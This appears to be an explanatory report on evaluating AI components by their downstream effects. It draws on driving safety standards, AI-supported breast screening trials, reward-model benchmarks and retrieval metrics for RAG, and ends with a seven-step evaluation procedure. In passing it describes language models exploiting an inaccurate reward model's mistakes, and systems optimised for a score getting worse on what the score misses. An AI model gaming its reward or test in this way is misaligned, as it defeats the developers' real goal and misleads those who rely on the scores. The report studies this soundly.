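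UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists hazards and weaknesses that the argument must address, including those of perception and machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no minimum score for the detector. Developers must also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. For the claim that a car waits for stopped school buses, a suitable indicator would be the share of those buses it passes illegally. If that share stayed too high after a software fix, the developer would have to revise the claim or the car.

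None of the three standards requires a planning-aware metric. But mAP or NDS alone would be weak evidence under any of them, because developers have to connect the component's errors to harm. A PKL score doesn't make that connection either, since nobody has established how many nats correspond to an acceptable risk. Detection rates by distance and Topan and colleagues' perception zones fit a safety argument more easily, because developers can use them to state what the detector must find and where.

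### Rules that test the vehicle's response

Legal requirements also focus on the vehicle. In 2019 the NTSB found that the US had no mandatory performance standards for automated driving systems, and that submitting a safety assessment was voluntary. NHTSA has since ordered companies to report certain crashes. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which covers ordinary new cars, tests for both missed obstacles and false alarms. The car must stop for vehicles and pedestrians in set scenarios, and must not brake noticeably when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. The rule resembles a decision loss with a pass mark, because detections are judged by the braking they produce.

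UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, comes closest to putting a planning-based limit on perception. For cars that use the system at up to 60 km/h, the manufacturer has to declare a forward detection range of at least 46 m. The regulation also defines when the car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in. If the closing speed is v, in metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, exceeds

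v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the second is a fixed allowance for delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. If the detector reports the other vehicle too late, the car fails even if the detector has a high mAP.

A UN working group drafted a broader global regulation on automated driving for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, vehicle tests and monitoring in service, and sets no detection score. California's Department of Motor Vehicles likewise acted on what cars did. It restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026 because the company's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction applied whether or not the cars had recognised the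 closed lanes.

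## Evaluating other AI components by what is done with their outputs

Many AI components outside driving also pass their output to a person or a program that acts on it, and their developers usually score them by accuracy. Researchers have compared the accuracy of such components with the results of using their outputs in medical screening, language model training, and document search for language models.

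### Breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The trial therefore tested the AI together with the radiologists and the rule that set how many of them read each examination.

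The detection rates in the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
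| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers screening found divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. About 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm in each group, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women.

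Interval cancers are a more direct measure of harm than detections, but the evidence on them is weaker. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. Earlier treatment may still help some of these women, but sensitivity rises by the same amount whether or not the treatment helps.

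A more accurate AI does not necessarily improve screening either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the newer version did so for 44.5% and the older one for 45.0%, so the only gain was on cancers that radiologists had already caught. That gain could still matter in the Swedish arrangement, where a second radiologist reads the mammograms that get a top score, but it would matter less in a clinic where two radiologists read every mammogram anyway.

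In one of the two other trials in the review, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the detection rate was 1.04 times that of standard reading. In the other, in Korea, where one radiologist reads each examination, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates a combined figure for all three trials but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

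Conditions in a clinic can also make a system less useful than its laboratory accuracy suggests. Google developed a system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) examined its use in eleven clinics in Thailand. The system rejected about a fifth of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade, often because the rooms were badly lit. The clinics then had to refer those patients to a specialist, even if their eyes looked healthy. An accuracy score calculated only on gradable photographs would leave these patients out.

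### Reward models

Developers often train a language model further with a reward model, which scores its answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, or how often the reward model prefers the better answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the relationship between this accuracy and the quality of the trained language model "remains poorly understood".

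How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends partly on how developers use the model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues then tested reward models in two uses.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers (16 in this case) and a reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

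Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to update the language model itself. Malik and colleagues ran this training with 17 reward models. The weakest led to poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results, provided they suited the language model. Reward models built from a different base model than the language model often failed to improve it, even when they had top benchmark scores. Similarly, in driving, mAP separated very poor detectors from the rest but did not rank the good ones.

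Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of this mathematically. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Reward variance measures how widely they spread over the answers that the language model is likely to give. If V is the average reward variance at the start, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

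constant × V^(−1/3)

Suppose a language model gives a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.0001 for the first and 0.16 for the second. If everything else is equal, the minimum training time is about 12 times as long with the first reward model.

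Razin and colleagues tested this with six reward models, after putting their scores on a common scale. One with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11 improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models with higher variance. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the team built the perfectly accurate reward model to have low variance. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when a language model can start to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

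The same reward model can give widely varying scores to one language model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained.

Some reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and these reasons can reveal weaknesses that accuracy doesn't measure. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model in separate runs with two such reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the language model kept improving with Qwen3-14B but got much worse with RRM-32B. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on three benchmarks, and the share of its correct verdicts that rested on unsound reasons, such as preferring an answer for its bullet points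 when what made it better was its sympathy.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, accuracy (%) | RRM-32B, accuracy (%) | Qwen3-14B, unsound reasons (%) | RRM-32B, unsound reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Lai and colleagues propose a fidelity score that counts a verdict only if it and its reasons are both right. Across the reward models they used for training, this score correlated with the trained model's quality at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including two that the team had trained to give sound reasons.

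The fidelity score also ranked two versions of Qwen3-14B in the wrong order when their results were close. Training Qwen3-14B for accuracy alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the language model that learned from it averaged 59.4 on the independent tests, slightly more than the 59.1 with the original Qwen3-14B. Training for both accuracy and sound reasons raised the fidelity score to 54.0% and the language model's average to 61.7.

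### Retrieved documents

Many language models answer questions using documents that a search component, the retriever, finds. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Most metrics for retrievers come from web search. One common metric, nDCG, credits each relevant document, with more credit for higher ranks, because people read from the top and often stop early. A language model instead receives all the documents together, and an irrelevant one can lead to a wrong answer.

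Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six language models one passage that contained the answer to a question and four that did not. They measured how distracting a passage was by giving a model only that passage and finding the probability that the model tried to answer from it. Qwen 7B answered 87.8% of questions correctly when the four distractors were weak and 78.7% when they were strong. The other five models lost between 5 and 7 points. Both sets of passages receive the same score under conventional retrieval metrics.

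Their own metric gives distractors a negative value. Let p be the probability that the model declines to answer when it sees only one passage. The utility u of that passage is

- 1 − p if it contains the answer
- −(1 − p) if it does not

For k passages, the simpler version of the metric is

UDCG = σ( (sum of positive utilities + γ × sum of negative utilities) / k )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ sets the weight of distractors. Setting γ to 1/3 worked well on several datasets. Suppose the useful passage has a utility of 0.9. With four distractors at −0.1 each, the score is σ((0.9 − 0.4/3)/5), or 0.54. With four at −0.9 each, it is σ((0.9 − 3.6/3)/5), or 0.49. The metric's correlation with correct answers was up to 36% higher than that of conventional scores.

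The most harmful documents may be those that a good retriever is most likely to return. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) gave a language model one correct document and four others. The model answered more accurately when the other four were random than when they were the retriever's top results. A document on the right subject that lacks the answer is more likely to mislead the model, much as a phantom car in the ego vehicle's lane is more likely to affect its plan than a phantom behind it, which is more like a random document.

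For each of 2,724 questions, *Less is More for RAG* (2026) kept the language model and the five candidate documents fixed, and changed only which documents the model received and in what order. It found that nDCG did not reliably predict answer quality, especially when the model received five documents instead of one.

*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi, 2024) goes further and scores each document by the answer the language model gives from it alone. This raised the rank correlation with the whole system's performance by 0.168 to 0.494 over other methods, and used up to 50 times less graphics memory than running the whole system. But if two documents each hold half of an answer, both may score zero because neither produces a correct answer alone. Pham Cong and colleagues had to rule out a similar case in driving, where two objects change the car's action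 only when both are present.

Scores that need no language model can still work if they measure the right property. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of retrieving text and 10 of retrieving video for systems that write reports. They counted how many of the facts a report needed were in the retrieved material, and how many reached the finished report. The first count consistently correlated with the second, and more strongly than relevance did. This is partly because both counts use the same facts, and the study did not measure fluency or faithfulness to the sources. The correlation was weaker for systems that search repeatedly, because they can reword a query to make up for a poor retriever.

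Small changes to a metric can also affect how closely it matches human judgment. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), the chosen recall measure had a correlation of 0.35 with human evaluators' ratings, but a version that gave credit for retrieving any passage from the right document had a correlation of only 0.05.

### A procedure for evaluating a component

The driving results suggest seven steps for testing a component whose output feeds a decision.

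1. Name the system that will use the output and the decision it will make. PKL selected useful frames far better for its own planner than for a simple braking controller.
2. Write down the loss, including the cost of false alarms, and check whether reasonable changes to it alter the result. In Cong and Luong's main braking tests, unnecessary braking accounted for 73% to 96% of the harm done by higher resolution. On the full set of 850 nuScenes scenes, braking too gently accounted for 60% of the harm, but only 23% when the required braking was based on a vehicle ahead that may brake at 4 m/s².
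3. Run the downstream system on the truth and on a rival component's output. Even with true objects, the planner PDM-Closed failed on a tenth of its drives in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.
4. Repeat the test with a second downstream system. In the same tests, Diffusion Planner often did better with detections than with the truth.
5. Let the system's actions affect what it sees next. Training a planner on single plans gave Zhu and colleagues their best open-loop score and their highest collision rate.
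6. Keep a plain accuracy score as a diagnostic. Schreier and colleagues found that NDS predicted driving at least as well as two planner-based scores, and Rønnestad and colleagues saw a PKL score improve after they deleted a correct detection.
7. Test again when the downstream system changes, or when someone has optimised the component for the score. Models trained to raise the PDM score sometimes got worse at keeping to their lane, which the score did not measure.

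The last step applies to robots too. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots on a reward that another model calculated from images. The robots' success rate rose, but one kind of failure became more common, so a retest that measured only overall success would have missed the problem.

To apply the steps elsewhere, suppose a company wants to choose a retriever for an assistant that answers staff questions about company rules. The assistant either answers or says that it doesn't know, and the company treats a wrong answer as ten times as bad as not answering. It tests the assistant on 1,000 questions with the current retriever, with a rival retriever, and with the correct documents chosen by hand.

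| Source of documents | Wrong answers | Refusals | Loss, wrong answer costs 10 | Loss, wrong answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current retriever | 80 | 100 | 900 | 500 |
| Rival retriever | 90 | 40 | 940 | 490 |
| Correct documents | 30 | 20 | 320 | 170 |

The rival retriever leads to 870 correct answers and the current one to 820, but the rival's loss is higher if each wrong answer adds 10 to the loss. The rival's loss is lower when a wrong answer counts less than six times as much as a refusal. Even with the correct documents, the loss is 320, and the company would have to improve the language model to reduce it further.

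The company should then repeat the test with another language model, since passages that distract one may not distract another. It should also let staff use the assistant for a while. They may act on a wrong answer, but after a refusal they may rephrase the question and succeed, which would make refusals less harmful than the company assumed.

### Where the procedure is harder to apply

A detector in a car usually feeds one planner, which its developers know. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list everyone who will use it or what they will do with its answers. Suppose model A has a loss of 10 in one use and 30 in another, while model B has losses of 20 and 15. A has the lower average loss only if the first use makes up more than 60% of the total. A developer who doesn't know the mix of uses can report both results but cannot say which model is better overall. The developer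 can still test the uses in which errors would do the most harm, but this leaves out unanticipated uses.

People also change how they work with a component. A planner with fixed rules responds to false alarms the same way however many it receives, but a radiologist may start to ignore an AI that gives many false alarms, or look less carefully at examinations that a reliable AI has scored as low-risk. The Swedish trial's results include the effects of any adjustments its radiologists made during the trial, but they might behave differently after years with the system. Repeating the test on stored mammograms would not detect such a change, because the change is in how radiologists use the AI.

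Often nobody knows the truth at the time of the decision. Doctors may take two years to learn that a screening missed a cancer. For many reward models, researchers have no independent source of truth, so they use another AI instead. Razin and colleagues treated a separate reward model's scores as the truth, and Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both to write most of the reference reasons and to judge other models' reasons against them. A component that makes the same mistakes as the judge will then look better than it is.

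*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also uses an AI judge, which agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's answer pairs. But people had rated the better answers at about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the worse ones at about 1.5, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge would match people on close cases.

That benchmark also shows how people can disagree about the loss. Both answers in each pair are usually accurate and relevant, and they differ in whether they suit one particular user, so the right answer for one person can be wrong for another who asks the same question. When the researchers trained language models with different reward models, the results had a rank correlation of 0.37 with scores on their benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 with scores on two older ones. A correlation of 0.37 is still weak, although they describe their benchmark as a faithful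 predictor of training results. Drivers and passengers disagree about comfort and speed, but nearly everyone wants to avoid a collision. People don't agree to the same extent about the best answer to a question on art or lifestyle.

### What task-agnostic scores do better

A task-agnostic score measures a component without reference to any one use, so different groups can compare their results directly. In Norwegian breast screening, four AI systems had areas under the curve (AUC) between 0.921 and 0.928. The AUC is the probability that the AI gives a higher score to a random examination with cancer than to a random one without. A screening programme can see from these figures that the systems separate examinations with and without cancer about equally well, before it decides how radiologists will use the systems.

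Such scores also take less work to produce. Malik and colleagues could score a reward model by running it on a fixed set of answers, but had to train a language model for each test of reinforcement learning. Samuel and colleagues point out that people can label a document once and reuse the label for any retriever, but must judge every generated report anew. Language models also vary in what they write from the same documents, which adds noise to a comparison of retrievers.

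A score that doesn't depend on the downstream system also remains valid when that system changes. The passage utilities of Trappolini and colleagues apply to one language model, so a team that replaces the model has to recalculate them, but a label that records whether a passage contains the answer stays correct. For a component with thousands of unknown users, such labels may be the only measure they can all use. Each user can then test the few best candidates in their own system.
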